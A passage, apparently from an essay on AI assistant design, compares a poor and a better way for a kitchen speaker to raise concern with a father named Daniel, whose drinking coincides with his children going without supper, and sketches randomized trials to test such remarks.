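The poor remark to Daniel may be accurate, but it shames him in front of his children and starts an argument about drinking when the urgent problem is that they haven't eaten. The better version begins with supper, which he can still do something about that day. If he says it has been a bad week, the assistant can offer to order food for six o'clock.

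If the assistant leaves out the drinking, Daniel may sort out supper and go on drinking. But he is more likely to discuss supper than alcohol with a kitchen speaker, and the average effect of brief advice on drinking is small. If he asks whether the assistant has noticed how much he drinks, it should answer truthfully.

Nobody has tested whether the better remarks work better. A maker could start by randomly assigning users who agree in advance to hear nothing, a plain fact, or a poor or better expression of concern. For remarks about medication, it could measure prescription refills, how users say the remarks made them feel, and how many devices are still plugged in six months later. A trial about children's meals would need independent researchers and a plan for any child found to be in danger.
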